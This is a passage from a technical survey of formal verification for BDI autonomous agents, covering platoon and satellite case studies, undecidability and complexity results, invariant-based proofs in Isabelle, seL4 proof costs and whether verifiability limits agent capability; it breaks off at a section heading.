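A vehicle platoon is a line of cars or lorries that automatically follow a lead vehicle with a human driver. In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016) gave each following vehicle a Gwendolen agent that sends the leader requests to join or leave and switches the automatic speed and steering controls on and off. Some of the platoon's requirements involve deadlines, which AJPF cannot express. The researchers therefore checked the timing with Uppaal, a model checker for timed automata (state machines with clocks).

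| | AJPF | Uppaal |
|---|---|---|
| Model | the code of one follower | a leader and three followers, as timed automata |
| Example of a result | without the leader's agreement, the follower never starts to change lanes | joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds |
| Time | about 12 hours | less than 3 seconds |

They reported no state counts, and they considered it infeasible to check the whole platoon in AJPF.

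A theorem in the paper combines the two results to show that the complete platoon meets both sets of requirements. For AJPF, the researchers removed the clocks from their model of the vehicle and its communications, so "a reply within three seconds" became "a reply eventually". This is an over-approximation, so whatever AJPF proves about the agent's decisions also holds when the deadlines apply. For Uppaal, they replaced each agent with an automaton that has the same inputs and outputs but no beliefs or goals. They assumed that an agent's reasoning takes no time, so the automaton has the same timing as the agent.

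The theorem applies only to requirements that can be split. Each belief formula has to concern a single agent, and timing operators and belief operators must not be nested. For example, "The vehicle finishes within five seconds, and the agent believes it has started" can be split, but "Within five seconds, the agent believes it has started" cannot, because neither model contains both the clock and the belief.

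The Uppaal automata are the least reliable part of the verification, because the researchers built them by hand. To test the automata, the researchers extracted formulas describing their behaviour and verified these on the agent code. This is good evidence, but not proof, that the automata match the code. The published durations also don't fit the published result. Adjusting the spacing and closing up each take 10 ± 5 seconds, and a lane change takes 20 ± 5. Joining involves one lane change and three of the shorter steps, so it should take between 30 and 70 seconds. The verified range of 50 to 90 seconds would fit steps of 10 to 20 seconds and a lane change of 20 to 30. Either the model used these longer durations or the paper misstates them.

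The verified agent lacks two procedures. One keeps the platoon safe during a temporary delay, and the other dissolves the platoon if the delay is permanent. When Kamali and colleagues added them, the state space grew so much that AJPF could not verify any property. Checking one agent at a time did not help because this single agent was already too large. Of the limits in these studies, this one most directly restricts what the agent can do, since the researchers had to leave out its responses to an emergency.

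### Adding a lane-change controller

In the 2016 platoon, the driver changed lanes. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) adds a controller for lane changes. Each vehicle reserves the stretch of road it occupies and the stretch it needs for braking. A vehicle that wants to change lanes first claims space in the next lane, much as a driver uses a turn signal. It may reserve that space only if no other vehicle has claimed or reserved any part of it.

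An existing proof in Isabelle/HOL, an interactive theorem prover, showed that reservations never overlap if all vehicles follow this rule and keep their distance from the vehicles in front and behind, so the researchers only had to show that the new controller follows the rule. They then used Uppaal to confirm, for a leader and four vehicles, that the platoon cannot deadlock and that the old time limits for joining and leaving still hold, with hardly any change in checking time.

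The researchers did not run AJPF again, because the new controller exchanges the same messages with the agent in the same order. This avoided a 12-hour check. However, the paper describes the agent code as unchanged in one place and as reused "with only minor changes" in another. If any plan changed, the old result does not strictly apply to the new code.

Kamali and colleagues distinguish their method from assume-guarantee reasoning. They keep all the components in every check and simplify the ones that don't matter for the requirement being checked. This avoids having to work out what each component guarantees, but leaves more of the state space.

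### A cruise-control agent and an existing proof

The cruise-control example in the satellite study relies on an earlier proof by Loos and colleagues, who used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for programs that control physical systems, to show that cars don't collide if their controllers obey certain constraints. Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that has a target speed and follows the UK Highway Code on overtaking, and used AJPF to check whether it also obeys those constraints.

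The main constraint concerns the distance to the car ahead. In the worst case, the following car accelerates as hard as it can (A) for the whole reaction time (ε) and then brakes as weakly as the model allows (b), while the car ahead brakes as hard as possible (B). With x for position, v for speed, and the subscripts f and l for the follower and the leader, the distance is safe if

x_f + v_f²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv_f) < x_l + v_l²/2B.

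The left side is where the follower stops, and the right side is where the leader stops. Dennis and colleagues print the formula without εv_f, which is probably a misprint. Without that term, the required gap for a car at 30 m/s would be 21 metres too short if ε is 0.5 s, A is 2 m/s² and b is 5 m/s². AJPF could not detect such a mistake in the running system, because the agent receives `safe` as a percept and its proof assumes that another component calculated it correctly.

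AJPF's result, that the agent accelerates only if it believes the distance is safe, covers only part of what the KeYmaera proof requires. The controller in that proof has only three options: brake, choose any acceleration if the distance is safe, or stay still if the car has stopped. A moving car that is too close must therefore brake. The requirement checked in AJPF does not include this, so an agent that held a steady speed while too close would still pass. The published code has a plan for braking when the distance stops being safe, so the agent may well obey the full constraint, but combining the two proofs would also require checking that it always brakes when it should.

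### One protocol out of a larger program

A team can also verify a single critical part of a program. The winners of the 2019 Multi-Agent Programming Contest wrote their agents in Jason, a BDI language. Each agent starts with its own map, with its starting position as the origin, and agents merge their maps when they meet. *Formal Verification of a Map Merging Protocol in the Multi-Agent Programming Contest* (Luckcuck and Cardoso, 2021) models only the messages in this procedure and omits the maps themselves. It uses the notation CSP and its model checker FDR.

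With three agents, the model has 1,597,190 states. The results were as follows:

| Check | Three agents | Four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Six scenarios, each | about 1 s | 89 to 107 s longer |
| Three exhaustive checks, each | 3 to 9 s | used all 8 GB of memory |

The scenario checks show only that the model can behave as intended in a given situation, not that it always does. One of the exhaustive checks gives a stronger result, that the protocol cannot get stuck before one agent coordinates the maps of all three.

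These runs are much faster than anything in AJPF, but FDR checks a model and not the agents' code. One person wrote the model by hand, working part-time for about a year. The result also depends on the rest of the program, because Luckcuck and Cardoso assume that every agent eventually replies. The team's agents failed many times during the matches they won, and the cause of most of these failures is still unknown. The proof makes the merging protocol a less likely cause, but does not rule out a mistake in its code.

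Adding a fourth agent made the scenario checks take about a hundred times as long. Even a well-chosen part of a program can therefore become too large to check as agents are added to it.

### Proving a result for any number of agents

Parameterised verification proves that a requirement holds for any number of agents running the same program. One way to do this is to find a cutoff, a number c such that if the requirement holds for up to c agents, it holds for any larger number. The checker then only has to search a few small systems.

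Cutoffs exist only for some kinds of system. Typically, all the agents must run the same finite-state program, treat each other alike, and communicate in a fixed pattern, such as passing a token round a ring. The requirement must also concern a fixed number of agents, such as any two of them. The map-merging protocol does not treat agents alike, because the agent with the lowest number has priority, so a successful check with three agents does not prove that the protocol meets its requirements with ten.

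Induction is another way, and it was used for the cruise-control constraints. Dennis and colleagues describe how Loos and colleagues worked up from two cars in one lane to any number of cars and lanes. In the two-car model, the car in front may accelerate or brake in any physically possible way, including anything it might do while following a third car. For a single lane, the two-car result therefore applies to every neighbouring pair in a queue of any length. The proof is deductive, so it has no state count that grows with the number of cars.

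The satellite team would be harder to extend. A follower takes orders only from the leader, so its proof would still hold in a larger team. But the leader can receive one more message for each additional follower. With eight followers instead of four, the checker would have to try 256 combinations of messages after every action instead of 16.

The wording of a requirement can also stop a result from extending to more individuals. The rescue lifter has a single belief, `free(human)`, which is enough for one trapped person. If there were two, freeing the first would make the belief true, and none of the printed plans removes it, so the requirement that a message leads to this belief would hold for the second person even if the lifter did nothing for that person.

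### Finding the assumptions

All of these arguments depend on finding the right assumptions. If an assumption is too weak, the first part fails its check because of behaviour that the second part would never produce, and if it is too strong, the second part doesn't satisfy it. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998), in *You assume, we guarantee*, tried the method on large verification problems and found that it offered no "instant solutions" and that its success depended critically on constructing suitable abstractions of the components.

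Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008), in *Learning to divide and conquer*, generate assumptions automatically with L*, an algorithm that learns a finite automaton from answers to queries about it. The algorithm proposes an assumption, and a model checker tests whether the first part of the system meets the requirement under that assumption. If it does, the checker tests whether the second part satisfies the assumption. If both tests pass, the proof is complete. If either fails, the checker produces a counterexample, which either reveals a real fault in the system or shows how to correct the assumption. After a correction, the process repeats.

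Automating this method does not guarantee a reduction in the computation needed for verification. *Automating and evaluating assume-guarantee reasoning*, a thesis, and *Breaking up is hard to do* (2008), an evaluation of the automated method, both state only that analysing the parts separately "may" reduce it. One reason it may not is that the learned assumption can become almost as large as the part it describes.

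The slow checker is a further obstacle for BDI programs. If each round needed a new 12-hour run of the platoon agent, ten rounds would take five days. Exporting the agent's state graph once and learning from it would be more practical. Kamali and colleagues planned something similar in 2016, when they proposed using AJPF to build the Uppaal automata automatically, which would also remove the hand-built link in their argument.

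### Circular assumptions and unknown agents

Combining two proofs can be unsound if each relies on the other. Suppose the searcher sends a person's location only after the lifter confirms that it is ready, and the lifter confirms only after it receives a location. Each robot passes its own check because it does its part if the other does, but together they wait forever. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* (2010) notes that compositional rules can be "delicate" to use because some are circular in form.

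Some circular arguments are valid. Suppose each of two parts behaves correctly at the start, and continues to do so at each later step as long as the other has behaved correctly up to then. Neither can then be the first to go wrong. This reasoning works for requirements that something bad never happens, but not for requirements that something good eventually happens, because both parts can delay indefinitely. The published rescue argument avoids this problem because it runs in one direction, from the find to the message to the rescue.

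For the satellite proofs, Dennis and colleagues read the code of the other agents to work out which messages a given agent could receive. They state that their analysis does not cover unknown agents, corrupted messages or malicious agents that send conflicting information.

The checker narrows this gap by delivering the known messages in every combination, whether or not they are true. A proof that the leader never assigns two satellites to one position therefore also covers a follower that lies about being in place. However, the proof that the formation is eventually complete concerns only what the leader believes, and a lying follower could make that belief false without violating any of the proof's assumptions.

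## What theory rules out, and what proof without enumeration avoids

The methods so far raise the size at which a search becomes impractical, and a better tool might raise it further. But two results from the theory of computation apply to every possible tool. No procedure can answer every question about the behaviour of an agent whose memory can grow without limit. Such procedures exist for agents with finite memory, but none is known to be fast on every program.

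### An agent that can carry out any computation

A BDI agent needs few features to be a general-purpose computer. In the framework behind AJPF, as Dennis and colleagues describe it, an agent's beliefs are first-order formulas, whose terms can be nested. A single belief can therefore hold a number of any size, written as 0 for zero, s(0) for one, s(s(0)) for two and so on.

Two such numbers are enough. A counter machine is a numbered list of instructions that work on two counters, A and B. An instruction either adds one to a counter, or tests whether the counter is zero and subtracts one if it is not. Each instruction also names the one to go to next. Marvin Minsky proved in the 1960s that such machines can carry out any computation, though very slowly. The agent below runs a small one, starting with the belief `a(0)` and the goal `step(1)`:

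| Instruction | Trigger | Guard | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: add one to A, go to 2 | `+!step(1)` | believes `a(X)` | `-a(X)`, `+a(s(X))`, `+!step(2)` |
| 2: if A is zero, go to 9 | `+!step(2)` | believes `a(0)` | `+!step(9)` |
| 2: otherwise subtract one, go to 1 | `+!step(2)` | believes `a(s(X))` | `-a(s(X))`, `+a(X)`, `+!step(1)` |
| 9: halt | `+!step(9)` | none | `alarm` |

The requirement that the agent never takes the action `alarm` holds if and only if the machine never halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it halts. A tool that could decide this requirement for every agent program would also decide halting, so no such tool can exist.

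The same construction works for any property of an agent's actions that some programs have and others lack, a general result known as Rice's theorem. If an agent that does nothing forever lacks the property, we can choose a program that has it and build an agent that first silently runs a counter machine, then starts the program only if the machine halts. This agent has the property exactly if the machine halts. If doing nothing forever satisfies the property, the same argument works with a program that lacks it.

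Banning nested terms does not stop an agent program from simulating a Turing machine if its intentions can still grow without limit. Bordini and colleagues explain that each intention in AgentSpeak is a stack of plans, and a plan that calls a sub-goal puts another plan on top. Two unlimited stacks can hold the two halves of a Turing machine's tape, because the machine reads and writes only where the halves meet.

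The theorem rules out only a method that succeeds on every program, so a proof about one particular agent may still be possible. For example, the agent in the table never raises the alarm, because A is always one when the agent reaches instruction 2.

### What a finite program gives up

The translation to SPIN avoids undecidability by capping the agent's beliefs, events, intentions and messages. If the search finishes without reaching a cap, the result also holds without the caps, because they never restricted a run. But an agent that counts its deliveries eventually reaches any cap. The translator supports arithmetic, and Bordini and colleagues leave the user to keep the numbers within a finite range.

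Capping everything is stricter than necessary. *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi, 2015) limits only the number of facts that can hold at any one time. Its example is a warehouse with a shipping dock and k storage locations, each with room for one item. Infinitely many different items can pass through the warehouse, but it holds at most k + 1 at once.

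They prove that requirements on such a system are decidable, even when they are written in a rich temporal language that can follow an item from one moment to the next. The proof relies on renaming. If two situations differ only in which items are present, the checker can treat them as one. With three storage locations and the dock, there are only 2⁴ = 16 patterns of full and empty places. The actual construction needs more states because it must track which item moved where, but the number is finite.

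A designer can force any system into this class by blocking every action that would exceed the bound. De Giacomo and colleagues give the example of a phone that won't take another photo until its owner deletes one. Blocking actions means the agent can no longer do some things it could do before, and a badly chosen bound can leave it with no possible action. They therefore advise designers to include actions that remove facts. Another option is to let facts expire after a fixed number of steps.

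For the result to cover a BDI program, the program's intentions and unread messages would have to stay bounded too. The result does not cover the agent with the counters, because arithmetic on unlimited numbers needs an unlimited table of which number follows which.

Uncertainty can also make verification undecidable. *On the Verification of Belief Programs* (2022) studies programs whose agents hold probabilities instead of plain beliefs. Verifying a requirement with an unbounded "until" is undecidable for these programs, and "eventually" is a special case of "until". A limit on the number of steps, such as "within ten steps", leaves only finitely many situations to check for each possible starting world, but the problem can still be undecidable if the program's description allows infinitely many starting worlds.

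### The standard results for finite programs

The computation needed to check a finite program depends on whether the checker receives the state graph itself or has to build it from a description. It also depends on the language used to state the requirements. AJPF uses a version of linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes single runs. In computation tree logic (CTL), each temporal operator also specifies whether it applies to all possible futures or to at least one.

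| Requirement language | State graph given | Concurrent components given |
|---|---|---|
| CTL | time linear in the graph and in the formula | PSPACE-complete |
| LTL | time linear in the graph, exponential in the formula; PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| CTL with operators for what agents know | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |

The LTL entry follows from how the checker searches pairs of program and automaton states, because the automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, prove a bound of the same form for sequential programs with random choices. AJPF's belief and goal operators don't affect the LTL entry, because the checker evaluates them in each state and then treats them as simple labels.

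A problem belongs to PSPACE if a computer can solve it using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, however long that takes. It is PSPACE-complete if every other problem in PSPACE also translates quickly into it. *The Complexity of Propositional Linear Temporal Logics in Simple Cases* (Demri and Schnoebelen, 2002) cites PSPACE-completeness as the well-known complexity of checking LTL requirements. A fast method for checking all LTL requirements would therefore give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

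The entries for concurrent components best match the situation of an agent programmer, who writes a few agents and an environment and never sees the state graph. *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Branching-Time Model Checking* (Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper, 1999) showed that a CTL checker needs memory polynomial in the size of the program's description, rather than in the size of its exponentially larger expansion. *The complexity of model checking concurrent programs against CTLK specifications* (Lomuscio and Raimondi) extended the result to requirements about what agents know, where an agent knows a fact if it holds in every reachable state that looks the same to that agent as the current one.

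A checker can stay within the memory bound, despite exponentially many states, by guessing a path to a bad state one state at a time and forgetting each state after leaving it. It stores only the current state and a step counter, and stops when the path is longer than the number of states. For a satellite with 31 yes/no inputs, one combination takes 31 bits and the counter takes another 31. A standard conversion replaces the guessing with systematic search and at most squares the memory.

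So, in theory, checking does not need the hundreds of gigabytes that a large explicit search would use, but it can still take exponential time. For a richer requirement language, the µ-calculus, Kupferman and colleagues prove that checking concurrent programs is EXPTIME-complete. De Giacomo and colleagues prove the same for their bounded systems. In these two cases, any method that handles every input must take exponential time on some of them.

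### Two agents with equally many states

All these results concern the worst case among programs of a given size. They don't show that any particular program is hard to check, least of all one written to be checked.

Suppose two agents each control a valve. Both receive 300 yes/no percepts, which can change in any combination before each decision, so both face 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Each agent may open its valve only if it believes the pressure is normal.

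The first agent has only one plan for opening the valve, and that plan's guard is the belief that the pressure is normal. The requirement clearly holds, regardless of the other 299 percepts.

The second agent opens the valve if 1,200 conditions all hold. Each condition involves three percepts, such as "percept 4 is present, or percept 17 is present, or percept 22 is absent". The requirement holds if no combination of percepts satisfies all 1,200 conditions while the pressure is abnormal. Deciding whether such a combination exists is the satisfiability problem, and no known method solves it quickly on every input. Current solvers handle many large instances, but some sets of conditions are too hard for them.

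The two agents differ in whether there is a short reason for the requirement to hold, and this difference can't be determined from their state counts. A programmer trying to meet a requirement usually has such a reason in mind, and the methods below are meant to use it.

### Sets of states as formulas

A symbolic checker such as NuSMV starts with a formula for the initial states and another for the possible transitions. It uses these to calculate a formula for the states the program can reach within one step, then within two, and so on until the formula stops changing. It then tests whether any of these states violates the requirement.

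The formula can be tiny even if the set is enormous. If 300 percepts can take any combination of values, the formula for the whole set is "true". Many symbolic checkers store formulas as binary decision diagrams, which test one variable at a time and store identical sub-cases only once. The set of combinations in which an even number of the 300 percepts are present has 2²⁹⁹ members, but its diagram has only 599 decision points, because at each variable it only has to distinguish whether the count so far is odd or even.

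The method fails when the set has no such regularity. The size of a diagram can depend heavily on the order of the variables. For some functions, including the middle digits of a product of two numbers, every order produces an exponentially large diagram. Deciding whether the second valve agent has any dangerous combinations is still the satisfiability problem.

Symbolic checking suits the satellite's percepts well, since most vary independently. But a symbolic checker needs the agent's transitions as a formula, and AJPF discovers transitions only by running the interpreter. Someone would have to translate the interpreter's rules into logic, including its handling of intentions and its Prolog-style reasoning.

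### An invariant for an infinite number of states

Deductive proof avoids computing the set of reachable states altogether. To show that something is always true, one looks for an invariant, a statement that holds at the start and that every possible step preserves. Such a statement holds in every reachable state, however many there are.

Suppose a warehouse agent keeps three numbers as beliefs: parcels received (r), parcels in stock (s) and parcels delivered (d). All three start at zero. The agent should never record more parcels delivered than received, so the requirement is d ≤ r. Because r can grow without limit, the agent has infinitely many states, and an explicit search would never end.

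The requirement d ≤ r is not itself an invariant. The state r = 3, d = 3, s = 1 satisfies it, but delivering one more parcel makes d = 4 and breaks it. The agent can never reach the first state, but d ≤ r alone does not rule that state out. A stronger statement, r = s + d with s ≥ 0, is an invariant.

| Step | Change | Why the invariant still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Start | r = s = d = 0 | 0 = 0 + 0 |
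| A parcel arrives | r and s rise by 1 | r + 1 = (s + 1) + d |
| The agent delivers a parcel, if s > 0 | s falls by 1, d rises by 1 | r = (s − 1) + (d + 1), and s − 1 ≥ 0 |

Since s is never negative and r = s + d, d ≤ r. Three small calculations cover infinitely many states. If the agent had twenty more yes/no beliefs about the weather and the traffic, an explicit search could have a million times as many combinations to visit, but the proof would need no new calculations as long as changes in those beliefs don't change r, s or d.

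The table treats each row as one step. In a BDI interpreter, the two changes in a row could be separate steps, and between them r would not equal s + d. The invariant would then also have to describe how far each plan has progressed. That would make it longer and harder to find, and finding it is the part of the work that takes insight.

The number of checks grows with the program, but not exponentially. Each action has to preserve each part of the invariant, so 22 plans and 22 parts require 484 checks.

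### GOAL agents in Isabelle

GOAL suits this kind of proof because its inventors designed it with a logic for reasoning about programs, which *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* presents. Jensen's *Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents* rebuilds a later version of that logic in Isabelle/HOL, the interactive theorem prover also used for the proof about platoon reservations. Isabelle's small core program checks every step, so it catches any mistake in the argument.

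The basic statement is a Hoare triple, {φ} a {ψ}, which means that if φ holds before action a, ψ holds afterwards. Jensen proved that "φ stays true until ψ becomes true" reduces to one triple for each action. If ψ can never become true, proving these triples is the step that shows φ is an invariant.

A second theorem covers progress. Suppose no action can make φ false without making ψ true, and at least one action always makes ψ true when φ holds. If the agent keeps trying every action, then once φ holds, ψ must eventually hold. A proof can chain several such results.

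Jensen's example agent collects a block using five actions: go to a room, go to a block, pick it up, return to the drop zone and put it down. The proof shows that the starting situation eventually leads to the agent believing it has collected the block. The proof has one link for each action, so the reduction requires about 25 triples, five for each link.

| | Size in Isabelle | Time to load |
|---|---|---|
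| Framework for GOAL agents | about 2,400 lines | a few seconds |
| Five-action example | about 1,100 lines | about a minute |

These 1,100 lines are a lot for an agent that has only one possible action at each moment and passes through only six situations on its way to the goal. A model checker could explore those six situations almost at once. Jensen calls the manual proofs tedious and explains that Isabelle's automation would need further work to suit them. The paper gives no figure for the labour involved.

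The example also lacks everything that made the satellite hard to verify. Jensen assumes that only the agent can change its own beliefs and goals, and that each action has a fixed outcome, so there are no percepts, failures or messages. In principle, a proof could treat the arrival or disappearance of a percept as one more kind of step. The satellite's 19 inputs would then add 38 steps to check against each part of the invariant, instead of multiplying the number of states by 524,288. The assumption that every action eventually gets its turn would not apply to these steps, since a thruster may never break.

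The logic is also limited to a single agent whose beliefs are plain propositions without variables, so a programmer has to write a separate belief for each block or room. *Generating Safe Autonomous Decision-Making in ROS* (2022) says the Isabelle work gives high confidence but objects that it can express only a subset of GOAL programs. Jensen also simplified the example from real program code, and the Isabelle proof does not cover the translation from GOAL code into the logic.

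Jensen (2021), in *Towards Verifying GOAL Agents in Isabelle/HOL*, reports that Alechina and colleagues had earlier used theorem proving to verify agents in simpleAPL, a reduced version of the BDI language 3APL.

### What a large proof cost

The small GOAL example is little evidence of whether deductive proof can handle a large program. The best measured case is seL4, an operating-system microkernel, the small core of software that has full control of the hardware. It is not an agent, but it is realistic in size and has far too many states to list. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. The proof covers 7,500 lines of the C and takes up about 200,000 lines in Isabelle, or 27 for each line it covers.

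Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe the method, which they call refinement. They wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel should do, and derived a more detailed, executable one from a prototype in the language Haskell. They then proved that everything the C code can do, the executable specification allows, and that everything the executable specification can do, the abstract one allows. This is the same inclusion of behaviours that makes an over-approximation safe, but here the specifications describe the kernel's full behaviour. The work took the following effort:

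| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and building the kernel | 2.2 |
| General proof tools, libraries and language frameworks | 9 |
| Writing the formal specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof from the abstract to the executable specification | 8 |
| Proof from the executable specification to the C code | 3 |

The kernel-specific proofs therefore took five times as long as building the kernel. In the first proof, 80% of the effort went into finding and proving invariants. Klein and colleagues estimate that a second kernel of this kind would need only six person-years of proof, since the tools and methods now exist.

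Some later proofs took less work because they built on this one. Proving that the kernel protects data against unauthorised changes took 7.4 person-months, an order of magnitude less than the researchers would have expected for a direct proof on the C code. However, every change to the kernel means repairing the proofs it affects. Small optimisations that took a day to program took one person two or three days to verify. After a change to the satellite agent, by contrast, a programmer could leave AJPF to rerun for 79 minutes.

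Verification uncovered 144 defects in the kernel's C code, in addition to the 16 that student projects and a port to another processor had uncovered before verification began in earnest. Most were simple mistakes, such as typing errors and missed updates, but many of those that verification found could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

Tests of CompCert, a C compiler that also has a correctness proof, suggest that such proofs hold up in practice. In a study cited on the seL4 project's website, testers spent about six CPU-years feeding it randomly generated programs. In early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler they had tested in which they could not find any wrong output code.

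The seL4 proof still assumes that the assembly code, start-up code, cache management and hardware are correct. An equally thorough proof for a BDI agent would have to cover the agent's plans, which are small, and also the larger interpreter that runs them.

### Proofs written by AI systems

Most of this cost is skilled labour, so an AI system that can write proofs could reduce it. The user doesn't have to trust the system, because Isabelle rejects an incorrect proof whoever wrote it.

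*Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) describes experiments in which AI agents formalise correctness proofs for algorithms from programming-language theory. The agents can edit proof files, search for known facts, inspect what remains to be proved, and call Sledgehammer, a tool that passes a goal to automatic provers. They also get a written guide to Isabelle style and efficient ways of working. The experiments examine whether agents can do this at reasonable cost, where the limits are, and whether proofs first written by humans take more or less effort to formalise than those first written by AI.

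Algorithms of this kind usually come with a precise mathematical statement of what they should achieve. Agent programs rarely do, so a success rate on such algorithms would not directly show how much labour would be saved on a satellite controller. The seL4 figures do give an upper limit on the saving. If an AI system had written all the kernel-specific proofs without human labour, the work on the specifications and those proofs would have fallen from 11.5 person-years to 0.5.

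The real saving would have been smaller, because the first stage of the proof led to some 500 changes in the two specifications, about half of them due to bugs in the design or algorithms. When a proof fails, someone has to decide whether the program or the specification is wrong, and the answer depends on what the system is for.

Isabelle cannot check whether a specification describes what people want. The warehouse agent would satisfy d ≤ r even if it never delivered anything. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because every requirement follows from them, and an AI system allowed to write its own assumptions could introduce a contradiction by accident. Jensen's framework guards against this by requiring a proof that the stated effects of the actions can all hold together.

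That check does not show that the stated effects are true. Like the AJPF proofs, Jensen's concerns only what the agent believes, so it would still hold if the gripper dropped the block on the way without the agent detecting it.

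## Does a demand for verifiability limit what an agent can do?

The verified platoon agent has no emergency procedures, because AJPF could not check the program once Kamali and colleagues had added them. If that case is typical, a rule that only verified agents may operate would keep the most capable agents out of use. The argument for this conclusion has four steps:

1. A more capable agent has to tell more situations apart, so it has more states.
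2. Exhaustive checking costs at least as much as the number of states it has to cover.
3. Abstraction and composition reduce this cost only by dropping distinctions that capability or safety needs.
4. Nobody may deploy an agent that nobody can check.

Capability here means the range of situations an agent handles and how well it handles them. All four steps are plausible, but each is stated too strongly.

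### A better agent with the same states

An agent must be in different states to act differently in two situations. It therefore needs at least a thousand states to respond correctly to a thousand situations that each call for a different action. The satellite program fits this pattern, with 33 states when no thruster could fail and 16,609 when any of them could.

Some improvements, however, happen outside the part of the system that the checker examines. The satellite agent specifies the position it needs to reach in the formation and requests a route from a separate numerical component, which calculates one and returns its name. The agent then passes the name to the control system with an instruction to execute the route. Dennis and colleagues could not list these names in advance, because the component generates them as it runs. But the agent's code never examines a name, so they gave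 every route the same one, `plan`.

This substitution is sound as long as the program only stores the name and passes it on, because such a program behaves the same way whatever the name is. But it hides one kind of mistake. If the agent asked for a new route after a repair and then executed the old one, both routes would be named `plan`, so the checker could not tell them apart. A second placeholder name would expose the mistake but add states.

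If engineers replaced the route planner with one that uses half the fuel and finds safe routes where the old one found none, the satellite could do more. But the agent's code, its possible percepts and the requirement would stay the same, so AJPF would still find the same 33 states in the same ten seconds.

The 33 states would also be unchanged if the planner steered the satellite into its neighbour. The proof shows only that the agent chooses well given its beliefs, and it assumes that executing a route leads the agent to believe it has arrived. Dennis and colleagues accept this limit, stating that their guarantees concern the system's decisions, not its external effects. They point out that the agent often replaces a human pilot or operator, while the underlying control system is already trusted. They therefore ask whether the agent decides as a human operator would, given the same sensor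 information. That is a sensible question about a decision-maker, but answering it does not assess the quality of the routes.

A better planner can still add states if the agent has to use the planner's output. Suppose the planner labelled each route with a fuel cost of low, medium or high, and the agent had different plans for each. The experiment without faults allowed four combinations of percepts. With three kinds of route instead of one, it would allow eight.

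The same difference appears in a small robot program that Winikoff (2010), in *Assurance of Agent Systems*, uses as a case study. The robot clears rubbish from a grid. It goes to a square with rubbish, picks up as much as it can carry and takes it to a bin. The basic version picks any suitable square or bin as its destination, and Winikoff describes two ways to make it more efficient:

- The robot always goes to the closest suitable square or bin. This adds no states, because the basic robot could already have made the same choice.
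- The robot keeps collecting until it is full. This adds states, because the robot can now arrive at a pile of rubbish with a partial load.

Both changes shorten the robot's travel, but only the one that adds a new kind of situation makes the search larger. The number of states depends on how many distinctions the decision core makes, and those distinctions are only one source of an agent's capability.

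### What an exhaustive check has to cost

The second step is true for an explicit-state checker such as AJPF, but the invariants and symbolic methods in the previous section can cover many states at once. In Winikoff's robot example, the agent has to finish a job as well as avoid mistakes.

Winikoff proves that the basic robot eventually clears the grid by defining a number that measures the remaining work:

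M = h/2 + the sum of w(ℓ) over all squares ℓ.

Here h is the amount of rubbish the robot is carrying, and w(ℓ) is the amount that it knows is on square ℓ. For a square it has not yet examined, w(ℓ) is N + 1, where N is the largest amount on any square. Each action has a predictable effect on M:

| Action | Effect on M |
|---|---|
| Examine a new square | falls by at least 1, from N + 1 to N or less |
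| Pick up t units | falls by t/2, since the square loses t and h/2 gains t/2 |
| Empty the load into a bin | falls by h/2 |
| Move | stays the same, but the next action is never another move |

M therefore keeps falling until it reaches zero, when the grid is clean and the robot is empty. The argument is no longer for a million squares than for nine. An explicit search would have to consider every set of squares the robot might have examined so far, and a million squares have 2^1,000,000 such sets.

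But somebody has to find M, and a small change to the program can invalidate the proof. Winikoff relaxes the guards of two plans so that the robot collects until it is full, which means several plans can apply at once. If the interpreter may choose any of them, a partly loaded robot can leave a pile for the bin without picking anything up, then leave the bin for the pile without emptying its load. It can go back and forth forever while M stays the same. The loop disappears if the interpreter always takes the first applicable plan in the printed order, but the proof then depends on that rule.

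As with the two valve agents in the previous section, how much work a proof takes depends on whether anyone can find a short reason why the requirement holds. The second step of the argument is therefore weak for programs written to be verified, because their programmers usually know such a reason. It is strongest for behaviour that nobody designed, such as behaviour an agent has learned.

### Learned perception

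Machine learning is now common in BDI research. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, report that dozens of new frameworks appear every year. They sort this work by whether learning occurs in the agent's beliefs, desires, intentions or actions. They cite verifiability as one advantage of BDI agents, but none of the survey's six research questions is about whether an agent remains verifiable after learning is added.

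Whether a demand for verifiability limits what an agent can do depends heavily on where the learning takes place. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* cautiously confines machine learning to narrow functions, such as recognising objects in images, and leaves executive decisions to the BDI agent. If a neural network detects an obstacle ahead of the rover in the nuclear waste store, the agent receives one belief. For the checker, this is one more yes/no percept, regardless of the network's size.

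This arrangement keeps the search small by dropping the kind of distinction described in the third step of the argument. The search leaves out which images the network mistakes for a clear path, even though the rover's safety depends on this. Suppose the network is right 98% of the time, its errors are independent, and the rover relies on it 100 times during a mission. The probability that the network makes no mistakes is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. In the other 87% of missions, the network makes at least one mistake, but it is still true that the rover never drives towards an obstacle that it believes is there.

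The verified decision core therefore needs evidence from another source. Tests on a large set of images can estimate the network's error rate, which AJPF cannot do. Dennis and colleagues hoped to combine the two kinds of evidence. In their example, sensor data and actions are each 98% reliable, and the proof would show that, 97% of the time, the agent never believes it is in a bad state. Such a result is weaker than an ordinary proof, but it doesn't require a less capable network.

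### Plans that arrive after the check

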